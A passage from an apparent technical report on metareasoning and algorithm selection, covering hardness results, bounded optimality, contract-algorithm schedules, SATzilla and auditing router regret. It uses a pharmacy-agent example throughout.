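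Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is hard even if the agent can examine each option only once, each examination has two possible results, and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. Their proof assumes a fixed limit on total effort. They left open how hard the problem is when the agent can buy as much effort as it likes, as the pharmacy agent can.

Finally, an agent may have to choose tests to find out what situation it is in. Another robot reaches a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 by descending a staircase and 1 by jumping a hole, but a wrong guess destroys it, so it walks away unless it is certain. It can test whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object hits the ground, and whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, for an expected gain of 1/3. If it has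 time for two, it should drop an object first and use the result to choose the second test. This raises the expected gain to 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests gives 1/3 or less.

Suppose each record a pharmacy agent can look up rules out some of the possible dangers, and the agent has time for ten lookups. Deciding whether any ten lookups can rule out every danger is the set-cover problem, which Conitzer and Sandholm used to prove that choosing tests is NP-hard. When a situation can produce different answers to the same test, the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The pharmacy agent can still get a good approximation by always picking the lookup that rules out the most remaining dangers. With 20 dangers, it will need at most 3.6 times the minimum number of lookups.

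All three results are about the worst case. They show that no fast method solves every instance exactly, unless fast methods also exist for all those other problems. A particular instance may still be easy, and a selector with two procedures and one warning feature is close to the easiest case. Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning. They suggest looking for methods that are usually fast, work for special cases, or come close to the best answer.

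A problem can also be easy in theory and still not worth solving exactly. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers an agent that plans a route to a goal when its actions have uncertain results. For such problems, the time needed to decide perfectly when to stop planning grows no faster than a fixed power of the time needed to plan. But that can still be much longer than the planning takes, so the agent would have to divide its time between planning and deciding when to stop, which restarts the regress.

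According to *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012), Guo proved in 2003 that algorithm selection is undecidable in general. This is the broadest negative result, and it means that no program can make the right selection in every case and always finish.

No program can always choose the better of two decision procedures. Suppose procedure A runs a program that might run forever and gives a perfect answer if the program finishes, while procedure B gives a mediocre answer immediately. If only the quality of the answer matters, A is the better choice exactly when the program finishes. A selector that always chose correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

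The argument depends on allowing any procedure, including ones that never stop. If an operator has five procedures, each with a time limit, and a way to score their output, it can run all five on a case and compare the results. This takes a lot of computation, but it is possible. Kotthoff similarly notes that finding the best choices for known problems is easy, but turning those choices into a rule that works on new problems is hard. Most of the selectors he surveyed still improved performance.

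### Judging the whole program

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of each choice it makes. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. In symbols, the best program is

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, and L_M is the set of programs that can run on it. E is the set of environments the agent may meet, with a probability for each. V is the average value of what happens when a program runs on M, including the consequences of acting late.

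No computer can work out the perfect chess move before its tournament clock runs out. But a bounded-optimal chess program, one with the best expected tournament results of all the programs a given computer can hold, must exist. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and nobody knows which of them is bounded-optimal.

This definition stops the regress because the selector is part of the program. Its running time and mistakes already count in V, so it needs no separate standard. The designer does the optimizing before the agent starts work. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a related strategy in philosophy, the "way of indirection", which means judging behavior by the process that produced it.

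An operator can correctly call its agent optimal in this sense even if the agent regularly harms patients. In the pharmacy, a bounded-optimal program would keep approving about six dangerous requests a month if every way of catching them had drawbacks that outweighed the harm it prevented.

### The mail sorter, step by step

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a machine that sorts letters by zip code. When a letter arrives, the machine runs one or more neural networks to read the code. Each network has a running time and an accuracy. Just before the next letter arrives, the machine receives a warning and uses the reading from the most accurate network that has finished. If none has finished, it sends the letter to a reject bin.

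In two cases, the machine gains nothing by having more than one network. If it knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but every second carries the same penalty, the best program is the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

The agent can gain from a second network when the arrival time is uncertain. In the simulation, a network that runs for t seconds is right with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), so networks that take 1, 2 and 3 seconds are right 59%, 83% and 93% of the time. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a rejected letter is worth nothing.

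| Program | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-second network | 0.9 × 0.593 | 0.53 |
| 2-second network | 0.8 × 0.835 | 0.67 |
| 3-second network | 0.7 × 0.933 | 0.65 |
| 1-second network, then 3-second network | 0.3 × 0.593 + 0.6 × 0.933 | 0.74 |

The sequence finishes its quick reading after 1 second and its careful one after 4. There is a 10% chance that the next letter arrives before either reading is ready, a 30% chance that only the quick one is ready, and a 60% chance that both are. The quick reading gives the machine a result to use if the next letter arrives between 1 and 4 seconds.

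With 40 networks to choose from, the best program is one of about a trillion possible sequences. Russell and Subramanian's method finds it by building up the answer in a table, which takes roughly a million steps for this many networks. In their simulation, when six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The improvement was larger when arrival times were less predictable.

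This is a proof of optimality, but for a very simple agent. The program treats all letters alike when choosing a network, whatever the handwriting. A pharmacy selector has to match procedures to cases, so its operator can't assume the proof applies.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small improvement anywhere in the program would show that it wasn't the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property on average if there is a number k such that, for every other program l′,

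V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

Here kM is the same machine running k times faster. If k is 3, the operator's program on a machine three times as fast does at least as well as any program could on the original machine. A worst-case version compares the lowest values the programs reach in environments of the same complexity, and it has to hold only above a certain level of complexity.

The value of this guarantee depends on k. A program that needs a machine three times as fast may be a good design, but one that needs a machine a million times as fast is useless in practice. An auditor should therefore ask how large k is rather than accept a statement that some k exists.

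### Why doubling the budget costs a factor of four

An agent may not know when it will have to act, but some procedures, called contract algorithms, need to know their time limit before they start and may produce nothing until it is reached. An operator can make such a procedure interruptible by running it repeatedly with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the result of the longest finished run. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) attributes this schedule to Russell and Zilberstein, who proposed it in 1991.

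The run with budget 2^n finishes at time

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1

The next run finishes at time 2^(n+2) − 1. If the agent is interrupted between these two times, the elapsed time is less than 4 × 2^n, so the longest finished run had a budget of more than a quarter of the elapsed time. The worst moment is just before a run finishes. At just under 31 seconds, for example, the 16-second run is almost done, but the agent has to use the result of the 8-second run.

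Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each budget is b times the previous one, the worst-case ratio of elapsed time to finished budget approaches b²/(b − 1). This equals 4 when b is 2, and 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. Bernstein and colleagues credit *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, by Zilberstein et al., with the proof that no schedule on a single processor can achieve a ratio below 4.

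More processors reduce the loss. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio with m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four. A good forecast of the interruption also helps. If the agent expects to be interrupted after 100 seconds, it can choose its budgets so that the last few are 12.5, 25 and 50 seconds. The 50-second run then finishes just in time, and the agent has a result from a run that used half of the elapsed time. If the forecast is wrong, that share is still a quarter in the worst case.

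The quarter refers to time. After 30 seconds, the agent has a result at least as good as a run planned for 7.5 seconds would have given, which may be nearly as good as a 30-second result or useless. If the agent needs 10 seconds to connect the antibiotic with the warfarin, it will miss the danger, because the longest run it has finished by then had a budget of 8 seconds. The guarantee also assumes that longer runs never give worse results. For a language model, the operator has to test this.

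Russell and Subramanian used the same schedule to build a universal program, which works for any deadline. For each budget, it runs the program that would be best if that budget were a known deadline. On a machine four times as fast, it matches or beats a program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. In the mail-sorting simulation, it had better throughput and accuracy than the tailor-made programs at every arrival rate, but only because it had the faster machine. To stop, it also needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target for how good the result must be.

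### Where the proposal falls short

Bounded optimality depends on the mix of cases the agent will meet, which someone has to estimate. In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, Das (2006) considers bounded optimality the right goal but asks what happens if that estimate is completely wrong. For example, a program that was optimal for last year's patients can perform poorly on this year's if doctors have started prescribing a new antibiotic. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't help anyone notice the change. Das proposes testing agents on problems that are as realistic as possible.

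The choice of environment also matters for agents that do many jobs. Das observes that an agent with limited resources may be bounded-optimal across all its tasks but not for any one of them. A model that checks prescriptions and writes marketing emails might do best on average by spending little effort on both. An auditor should therefore ask for results on prescriptions alone.

Finding the best program is usually intractable too. As Das notes, bounded optimality moves the burden from the agent to its designer, who now faces an enormous search. The designer still has to decide how long to keep looking, but this regress is milder because the designer searches once, while the agent would have to search on every request. Das suggests using the best known program for the expected set of problems. An auditor can check this because it requires comparing the agent only with named alternatives,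 not with every possible program.

The most serious objection for safety is that a constant-factor delay can kill someone, even if the factor is only four, which a computer scientist can ignore when comparing algorithms. In the intensive-care example from the previous section, a program needed 72 seconds to settle whether the patient should go on a ventilator. Suppose it had been a contract algorithm run with budgets of 1, 2, 4 seconds and so on. The first long enough run would be the 128-second one, which would finish 255 seconds after the start. The patient would struggle to breathe for three more minutes.

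If the hospital had a machine four times as fast, it would remove most of that delay, but it wouldn't help with an interruption that comes before the first run finishes. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule can guarantee any fixed ratio if interruptions can come arbitrarily early. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter also gets a warning before each deadline. They leave aside deadlines that come without warning.

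The mail sorter can respond even when interrupted early, because sending a letter to the reject bin takes no computing. A pharmacy agent can similarly hold a request when it runs out of time, but this works only if holding is safe. Waiting may harm a patient who has run out of heart medicine, and there is no safe default for a patient who can't breathe. For cases like these, the operator should choose the emergency action in advance and measure the agent's response time in seconds.

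### Guarantees, from unattainable to attainable

The table starts with guarantees that nobody can give and ends with ones that any competent operator can. For an agent like the pharmacy's, an auditor can reasonably require the last three and should be suspicious of any claim to offer one of the first three. None of the eight ensures that a particular dangerous request is handled carefully, so the operator has to ensure that separately.

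| Guarantee | Can an operator give it? | What the auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The best action in every case, without delay | No, because computing an action takes time | Withdrawal of the claim |
| 2. The best procedure for any case, from any set of procedures | No, because the general problem is undecidable | The cases and procedures the operator actually means |
| 3. The best use of limited thinking time in each case, counting the cost of choosing | Only for small or special problems | A proof, with its assumptions |
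| 4. The best possible program for this machine and mix of cases | Only for very simple designs, such as the mail sorter | A proof, and evidence that the mix is right |
| 5. A program as good as any other, if it gets a machine k times as fast | For some designs | The value of k, and evidence that the delay does no harm |
| 6. After the first run, a result at least as good as a run of a quarter of the elapsed time would give | Yes, if longer runs don't give worse results | Tests of that condition, and the length of the first run |
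| 7. Better results than named alternatives on a stated sample of realistic cases | Yes, by testing | The sample, the results and their statistical margin of error |
| 8. A fixed limit on the cost of selection, with a chosen default action when time runs out | Yes, by design | Logs that show both working, and evidence that the default is safe |

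## Choosing the procedures and the features that select among them

A selector can choose only among the procedures its operator gives it, using whatever it can check about a case beforehand. If the operator leaves out a procedure that some cases need, or a fact that would identify those cases, tuning the selector won't fix the omission. An auditor should therefore examine the lists of procedures and facts before looking at the selector's results.

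### Rice's model

The computer scientist John Rice described the problem in 1976, and Kotthoff's survey starts from his model. It has four parts: the cases, their features, the procedures and a performance measure. A feature is a fact that the selector can check before it chooses, such as whether the patient has recently started a new medicine. The selector, S, assigns a procedure to each combination of features. The goal is to choose S so as to get

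the best average of p(S(f(x)), x)

Here x is a case, f(x) its features, S(f(x)) the procedure the selector picks, and p that procedure's performance on the case.

The table applies the model to four invented pharmacy requests. Performance is the total cost of computing, staff time and harm, so lower is better. The search procedure costs $0.20 and leaves the antibiotic out of its estimates.

| Request | Out of stock? | New medicine? | Quick rule | Search | Deliberate reasoning |
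|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Usual blood-pressure tablets | No | No | $0.01 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| B. Skin cream, usual brand unavailable | Yes | No | $12.01 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| C. Warfarin, new antibiotic | No | Yes | $5,000.01 | $5,000.20 | $1.00 |
| D. Warfarin, new moisturizer | No | Yes | $0.01 | $0.20 | $61.00 |
| Total | | | $5,012.04 | $5,000.80 | $64.00 |

No procedure is best in every case. The quick rule is cheapest for A and D, but an agent using it in B orders the missing brand, which costs $12 to sort out. Only deliberate reasoning catches the danger in C, but in D the agent misreads a date while deliberating and holds a safe request, which wastes $60 of staff time.

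The most a selector could save is the difference in cost between the best fixed procedure and a perfect selector. The best fixed procedure is the one that would do best if the agent used it for every case. Here that is deliberate reasoning, which costs $64.00. A perfect selector is a hypothetical one that always picks the best procedure for each case. It would cost $1.22, so selection could save at most $62.78. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) uses the same two benchmarks under the names "single best solver" and "virtual best solver". If the difference is small, the operator may not need a selector.

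A real selector may get only a little of this saving. Requests C and D match on both features in the table, so a selector that uses only those features has to treat them alike. Its best policy is the quick rule for A, search for B and deliberate reasoning for C and D, at a total of $62.21. To save most of the rest, the selector needs a feature that separates C from D, such as whether the new medicine is on a list of drugs that interact with warfarin.

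### How solver competitions made selection pay

Much of the early evidence that selection works came from competitions between SAT solvers. SAT is the problem of setting each of a group of variables to true or false so that a list of logical conditions is satisfied, or proving that this is impossible. A solver can finish one problem in milliseconds and need weeks for another of the same size.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, compared seven strong solvers on thousands of competition problems, counting only those that at least one of the seven could solve within 20 minutes. A solver called March_dl04 solved 85% of the randomly generated problems but 42% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random problems and 84% of the industrial ones. The usual practice was to use the solver with the best average, which was March_dl04, for every problem.

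Their program, SATzilla, chooses a solver for each problem in four steps:

1. It runs one or two fast solvers for a few seconds in case the problem is easy. In five seconds, March_dl04 alone solved 43% of the mixed collection.
2. It computes up to 48 features, such as the number of variables and the progress of short trial runs.
3. It predicts from these features how long each solver would take.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it tries the next one.

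At the 2007 SAT Competition, where more than 30 solvers entered each category, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. In the researchers' tests on the mixed collection, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, including the time it spent choosing a solver, compared with 389 seconds for the best single solver.

SAT is a favorable setting for selection because when one of these solvers finishes, its answer is correct. A poor choice mostly wastes time, which is easy to record. The pharmacy's quick rule can wrongly approve a request, so an operator can't assume that selection will work as well there.

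### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search procedures do equally well on average across all possible problems, which is sometimes taken to mean that no procedure can be better than another. To illustrate the theorem, suppose each of three drawers may or may not contain a certain medicine, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whichever drawer a searcher opens first contains the medicine in four of the eight. What the searcher finds there gives no information about the other two drawers, so no rule for choosing the second drawer is better than any other on average across the eight arrangements.

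The average gives every arrangement equal weight, but Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that the problems people face are never spread evenly over all the possible ones. In the pharmacy, a recent change in a patient's medicines makes danger more likely, so a procedure that uses this fact can do better than one that ignores it. Wolpert and Macready's theorem also accounts only for the number of options a procedure tries, not its running time.

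The theorem rules out claims that a procedure is good in general. Wolpert and Macready add that even when the cases have a pattern, the operator has to know it and build it into the choice. An auditor can ask which pattern the selector relies on and whether it still holds for this year's patients.

Procedures with equal average scores can also have very different worst cases. Procedure A could beat procedure B by 45 points on two problems and lose by one point on 90 others. Their totals would be equal, but only B ever falls far behind. This limit differs from the general undecidability of selection, which concerns getting every choice right.

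### How many sample cases a selector needs

An operator usually builds a selector from a sample of past cases, and a selector that does well on the sample may do worse on new ones. Gupta and Roughgarden (2017), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, worked out how large the sample has to be. They treat choosing a procedure as a problem in statistical learning, like fitting a model to data. A sufficient number of cases is

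m ≥ c × (H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ))

H is the difference between the best and worst possible values of the performance measure. ε is the error the operator will tolerate in each estimated average, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε. d measures how varied the candidate selectors are, and c is an unspecified constant in the theorem. If the operator picks the selector with the best average on such a sample, it will probably perform within 2ε of the best one available.

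For a fixed list of procedures, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of procedures. If the selector can assign any procedure to each combination of features, d can be as large as that logarithm times the number of combinations. The table uses a measure from 0 to 1, with ε and δ both set to 0.05.

| What the operator chooses among | Largest d | Cases needed, before multiplying by c |
|---|---|---|
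| Two procedures, no features | 1 | 1,600 |
| Eight procedures, no features | 3 | 2,400 |
| Two procedures, three yes/no features | 8 | 4,400 |
| Two procedures, ten yes/no features | 1,024 | 410,800 |

Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations, and so eventually doubles the sample needed. Simpler rules need less data. For example, if the selector predicts each procedure's performance as a weighted sum of the features, the variety of possible predictions grows only linearly with the number of features.

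Halving ε or doubling H quadruples the required sample, which is a serious problem when harm is rare and large. In the running example, H is about $5,000, the cost of a miss. For requests without the warning feature, the procedures differ by only $0.85 per request, so the operator might set ε at $0.25 to detect the difference reliably. H/ε is then 20,000, and its square is 400 million. At 200,000 requests a month, that many would take 167 years to collect. The formula has to hold for every possible mix of cases, so a particular pharmacy may need far fewer. But 10,000 requests without the feature contain only one dangerous request on average, so their average cost depends heavily on how many they happen to include.

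The guarantee also requires the sample to come from the same mix of cases as the future requests, however large the sample is.

### Why adding a procedure can make a selector worse

A real selector works from estimates, so each extra procedure adds another chance of choosing one that tested well only by luck. A perfect selector would ignore an extra procedure whenever it was worse, so adding one could never hurt. Suppose an operator tries 20 versions of the quick rule, each of which misses 30% of dangerous requests, independently of the others. On a sample of ten dangerous requests, any one version has a 3% chance of catching all ten, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so and appear perfect.

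Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, analyzed this for portfolios, meaning the sets of procedures from which a selector chooses. Their procedures are versions of one algorithm with different settings. The gap between the selector's average on the sample and its expected performance on new cases is, leaving out logarithmic factors, at most about

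H × √((d̄ + κ)/N)

N is the number of sample cases, κ the number of procedures in the portfolio, and d̄ the complexity of the rule that selects among them. To keep this limit constant, the operator has to increase the sample in proportion to d̄ + κ. The required sample grows with the number of procedures, rather than with its logarithm as in Gupta and Roughgarden's result for a fixed list, because the operator also tunes the procedures on the sample. Balcan and colleagues proved that the gap can be this large even if the selection rule is extremely simple.

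They also tested the trade-off on CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, by varying one of its settings on auction problems. With 200,000 training problems, the selector kept improving on new problems as the portfolio grew to ten settings, though it improved more on the training problems. With small training sets and portfolios of up to 20 settings, each selector eventually started to do worse on new problems as the portfolio grew.

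SATzilla's designers also found that dropping a solver can help, and they kept only three of the seven solvers for random problems. Adding a model can likewise make a language-model router perform worse. In *Breaking the Tie* (2026), adding one model lowered average performance from 66.49% to 63.25%.

A sensible way to build a portfolio is to start with the best fixed procedure and keep adding the procedure that improves the set most. In the table of four requests, the operator would start with deliberate reasoning. Adding search would lower a perfect selector's total from $64.00 to $1.60, and adding the quick rule would lower it to $2.02. Search is therefore the better second choice, even though using it for every request would cost $5,000.80. *Retriever Portfolios* (2026) applies this method to programs that find documents for language models, and proves that the resulting set achieves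 at least 63% of the best possible value, minus a sampling error. That guarantee assumes perfect selection from the set, so the operator still has to test the real selector after each addition.

### Predicting once, trying in sequence or running everything

A selector can commit to one procedure at the start, try procedures in sequence, or run them all and compare. The table shows what each approach costs in the pharmacy if 10,000 of the 200,000 monthly requests go to deliberate reasoning. It leaves out the cost of checking features.

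| Approach | What the selector knows before committing | Computing cost per request | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict once | The features | $0.01 or $1.00 | $11,900 |
| Cascade | The features and the quick rule's result | $0.01 or $1.01 | $12,000 |
| Run both | The features and both results | $1.01 | $202,000 |

Predicting once takes the least computation, but Kotthoff points out that the system is then "stuck" with its choice and often never detects a bad one. A cascade allows a new choice after a result comes back, but according to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), it usually can't choose freely which model to try next.

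*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) compares one-shot selectors with cascades mathematically. In a cascade, the cost of a case that ends at the third procedure includes the cost of the first two. In the paper's simulated example, the best possible cascade therefore sent fewer cases to the third procedure than the best possible one-shot selector did. This hardly matters for the pharmacy, because the quick rule adds only a cent. If the first procedure cost half as much as the second, a cascade would have to escalate fewer than half of the cases to cost less than always running the second.

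A long cascade can also be harder to train well. Selectors often learn by minimizing a stand-in for the real loss, because the real loss is too hard to minimize directly. Liu and colleagues proved that a selector's excess loss is at most a constant times its excess loss on their stand-in. With two possible answers, such as approve and hold, and T procedures, the constant is T for a one-shot selector and 2^(T−1) for a cascade. Both constants are 2 for two procedures, but for ten they are 10 and 512. The cascade's constant is that high only if every decision to continue is close to a coin toss, and it falls sharply when the decisions are clear-cut.

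In the same simulated example, the one-shot selector needed many more labeled cases (ones with a known right answer) than did the procedures it was choosing among. To correct a trained selector, Liu and colleagues used its strongest procedure to predict the answers to 20,000 unlabeled cases and estimated how far off those predictions were from 1,000 labeled cases. The correction changed a choice only when the evidence favored the alternative with high confidence. It fixed more selection errors (10.65%) than it introduced (1.45%). The correction's guarantee applies to the average over a group of similar cases, so a rare dangerous case could still go to the wrong procedure.

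Running every procedure in parallel would match a perfect selector if the extra runs used no resources and the best result were easy to recognize, but neither is true in general. *Advances in MetaDL* (2022) describes an experiment in which Kashgarani and Kotthoff ran up to 32 SAT solvers at once on a 32-core machine. The solvers shared its memory, so more of them failed as the number of parallel runs rose, and selecting one solver worked better. In the pharmacy, the agent would also need a rule for disagreements. Holding every request that either procedure flags would be cautious, but it would produce the false alarms of both. Parallel runs would help an auditor by leaving both results on file for every case. An operator without the resources to run both procedures on every request could run both on a random sample.

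The first result in a cascade helps the selector only if it adds information that the features lack. If the features already include the drug, dose and date, the quick rule's approval adds no information about the antibiotic.

### Cases that look the same to the selector

No selector can separate cases whose features are identical. In the running example, a selector that checks only the warning feature can't distinguish the 19 dangerous requests that lack it from the 189,981 safe ones that also lack it. It could send some of these requests to deliberate reasoning at random, but a dangerous request would be no more likely to be sent than a safe one. Neither more training data nor a more sophisticated selector would change this.

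An auditor can check whether the features separate dangerous requests from safe ones by taking a request that turned out to be dangerous, finding the feature values the selector had at the time, and counting the safe requests with the same values. If there are thousands, a selector that tries to save time and computation will probably use the quick rule for the whole group. The operator can then add another feature or use the slower procedure for the entire group. When a language model decides for itself whether to think, there may be no written list of features, but its decision still can't depend on information that arrives later, such as a list of medicines.

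Features can also be missing. SATzilla stops computing them after 60 seconds and uses a backup solver that its designers picked in advance. This happened on 19% of industrial problems. A pharmacy agent needs a similar backup, because if the medicines list fails to load, a carelessly written program may record "no new medicine" and send the request to the quick rule. The auditor should test what happens when each feature is unavailable.

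### What the performance measure leaves out

A selector learns to do well on whatever its operator measures. Suppose the pharmacy measures only the share of correct decisions and the cost of computing, and combines them with the earlier router formula, in which λ is the weight on cost.

Deliberate reasoning uses 1 unit of resources and the quick rule uses 0.01. For requests with the warning feature, the quick rule is right 99.4% of the time and deliberate reasoning 99.96%. With λ at 0.01, the quick rule scores 0.984 and deliberate reasoning 0.980, so the agent uses the quick rule for these requests. It also uses the quick rule for requests without the feature, where the difference in accuracy is even smaller.

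The resulting selector is right on 99.97% of requests but approves about 66 dangerous ones a month. The original selector, which sends requests with the feature to deliberate reasoning, approves about ten. Better features or more data might not help, because the measure counts a missed bleeding risk as one error in 200,000. Comparing the selector with the best fixed procedure wouldn't expose the problem either, because the best fixed procedure by the same measure is the quick rule, and the two would tie.

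The choice of measure affected SATzilla too. When Xu and colleagues simulated the industrial category of the 2007 competition, SATzilla had the shortest average time and solved 87% of the problems. But it came third under the competition's scoring rule, behind a solver that solved only 72%, because the rule also rewarded other things, such as solving problems that few competitors could. The researchers then built versions that predicted the competition score instead of running time. This made it worthwhile to include some fast solvers that can never prove a problem unsolvable. They had previously left these out because choosing one for such a problem would waste the whole time limit.

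An auditor should ask for the exact measure the operator used to build the selector, then rescore the same choices with the harm from each error included. If this changes how the procedures rank, the operator has to rebuild the selector with the new measure.

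## Measuring the choices against a fixed procedure and a perfect selector

An agent's logs usually record the result of only one procedure per request, so an auditor has to rerun past requests with every procedure to find out whether a different choice would have been better. The auditor can then compare the selector's losses with those of the best fixed procedure and those of a perfect selector.

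### Rerunning each case with every procedure

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of past requests. For each one, restore the information the agent had at the time, such as that day's medicines list.
2. Run every procedure on every request, several times if its answers vary. Send the actions to a test copy of the system so that they don't reach patients.
3. Find the right answer without relying on any of the procedures, for instance by asking a pharmacist to review the record.
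4. Score each run by its full cost in computing, staff time and harm, and average the runs of each procedure on each request.
5. Add up the losses from the selector's actual choices, from each procedure used throughout, and from the best procedure for each request.

Selection regret is then

regret = average loss from the selector's choices − average loss from a better selector's choices

The figure means little unless the auditor states which better selector it refers to. Auditors usually use a perfect selector, but the best selector that could work from the same information the agent had is often a fairer comparison.

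Cascades need extra care because the quick procedure may act before it passes the case to the careful one. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, estimated the effect of escalation by joining recordings of separate runs. It acknowledges that this method doesn't show what happens after the quick procedure has changed something on the site. If the quick rule has already sent the warfarin to be packed, the careful procedure starts from a different situation, so the auditor should rerun the whole cascade.

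The perfect selector can identify which of the pharmacy's requests are dangerous, but it can't predict whether a particular run will miss the danger.

| | Computing | Misses | Loss from misses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule always | $2,000 | 65.7 | $328,500 | $330,500 |
| Deliberation always | $200,000 | 4.4 | $21,900 | $221,900 |
| Warning feature decides | $11,900 | 9.7 | $48,500 | $60,400 |
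| Perfect selector | $2,200 | 4.4 | $21,900 | $24,100 |

The best fixed procedure is deliberation. A perfect selector would save $197,800 compared with deliberation, and the warning feature saves $161,500, or about 82% of that. If the operator used the quick rule as the baseline instead, the share would rise to 88% with the same selector.

The remaining regret is about $36,300 a month. Of this, $9,700 comes from deliberating about 9,800 safe requests. The other $26,600 comes from only 19 requests, the dangerous ones without the warning feature, so an estimate from a random sample could easily leave out most of the regret.

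### Luck between runs

Language models often give different answers to the same question, and an auditor who runs each procedure only once can mistake this for a difference between procedures. Suppose two procedures each independently have an 80% chance of getting any case right. Choosing between them makes no difference, so even a perfect selector would be right 80% of the time. But in a table with one run of each, at least one procedure will be right on 96% of cases, so better selection will appear to offer a 16-point gain that is due only to chance.

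Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two ceilings. If p₁ and p₂ are the procedures' chances of success on a case, then

best single choice = the larger of p₁ and p₂

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The second formula assumes that the runs are independent. To reach that ceiling, the agent would have to run both procedures and recognize the right answer. In the pharmacy, a selector that could foresee the outcome of each run would lose only about $8,600 a month instead of $24,100. By that impossible standard, the warning feature would recover 76% of the possible gain.

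When each model is run only once, the estimated accuracy of a perfect selector can vary by more than perfect selection would add. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), Chen ran three models 30 times each on 500 competition mathematics problems. The best model was right 96.1% of the time, and choosing the best model for each problem would have raised this to 97.4%. With only one run per model, the estimate of this ceiling would have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which run was used. For one pair of models, the estimate ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, although perfect selection could add only about 0.6 points. Running the cheapest strong model three times produced at least one right answer about as often as running all three models once.

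Scores can change between runs even when the settings are identical. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), Lee put 294 questions to 14 models twice, with randomness set to zero and the same seed, and 5.37% of the 4,116 scores changed. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* reports that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change whether the smaller model seems good enough.

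The cases that matter most when choosing a procedure may be the least stable. In the website study, the cases where the options differed were the ones whose outcomes flipped between identical reruns. The agents in that study succeeded on only 2% to 36% of tasks, and the study predicts that selection would be easier to learn for an agent that solves most tasks.

A simple safeguard is to pick the winner for each case from one run and score it on another. *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this when comparing options for generating videos from text prompts. Picking and scoring on the same run gave a gain of 0.426 on its quality scale, while scoring on a fresh run gave 0.199, so about 47% of the apparent gain was reproducible. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which compares direct answers, long reasoning and other ways of running one model, uses a stricter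 test and counts an option for a question only if it is right in two independent runs. This penalizes options that are good but variable, so it gives a cautious estimate of what selection could achieve.

The share of the gap due to luck depends on the options the selector chooses among. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied five versions of one model that differed only in their training seed. Randomness alone reproduced 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113. But in a larger study of nine different models, about 93% of the gap remained after researchers replaced single runs with a majority vote over ten. An auditor can't assume either figure holds for another system and has to repeat the runs on the one being audited. In the pharmacy, the quick rule always gives the same answer, so it needs only one run per request. Running deliberate reasoning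 five times on 1,000 requests would cost $5,000.

### Three levels of gain

A selector can fall short of perfection because it lacks information or because it uses its information badly. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate these by measuring three gains over the best fixed model:

- what a perfect selector could gain if it knew which models would answer correctly
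- what the best possible selector could gain from the information available beforehand
- what the trained selector gains on new cases

They proved that the second gain is never negative and never exceeds the first. The third can't exceed the second, and it is negative when the selector does worse than the fixed model.

In the pharmacy, the first gain is $197,800 a month. The existing selector uses the warning feature as well as possible, so the second and third gains are each $161,500.

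Suppose a badly trained selector sent only a random half of the requests with the warning feature to deliberation. Its gain would fall to about $26,500, or 13% of what a perfect selector could achieve. The operator would lose $135,000 a month because the selector uses the feature poorly and $36,300 because it lacks information. A single regret figure of $171,300 would not show that retraining could recover most of the loss.

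The middle gain is easy to estimate when the information sorts cases into a few groups, since the auditor can find the best procedure for each group and add up the results. It is much harder to estimate when the selector reads free text. Even if one router finds no useful clues in the text, another might.

### Intervals that allow for choosing the baseline

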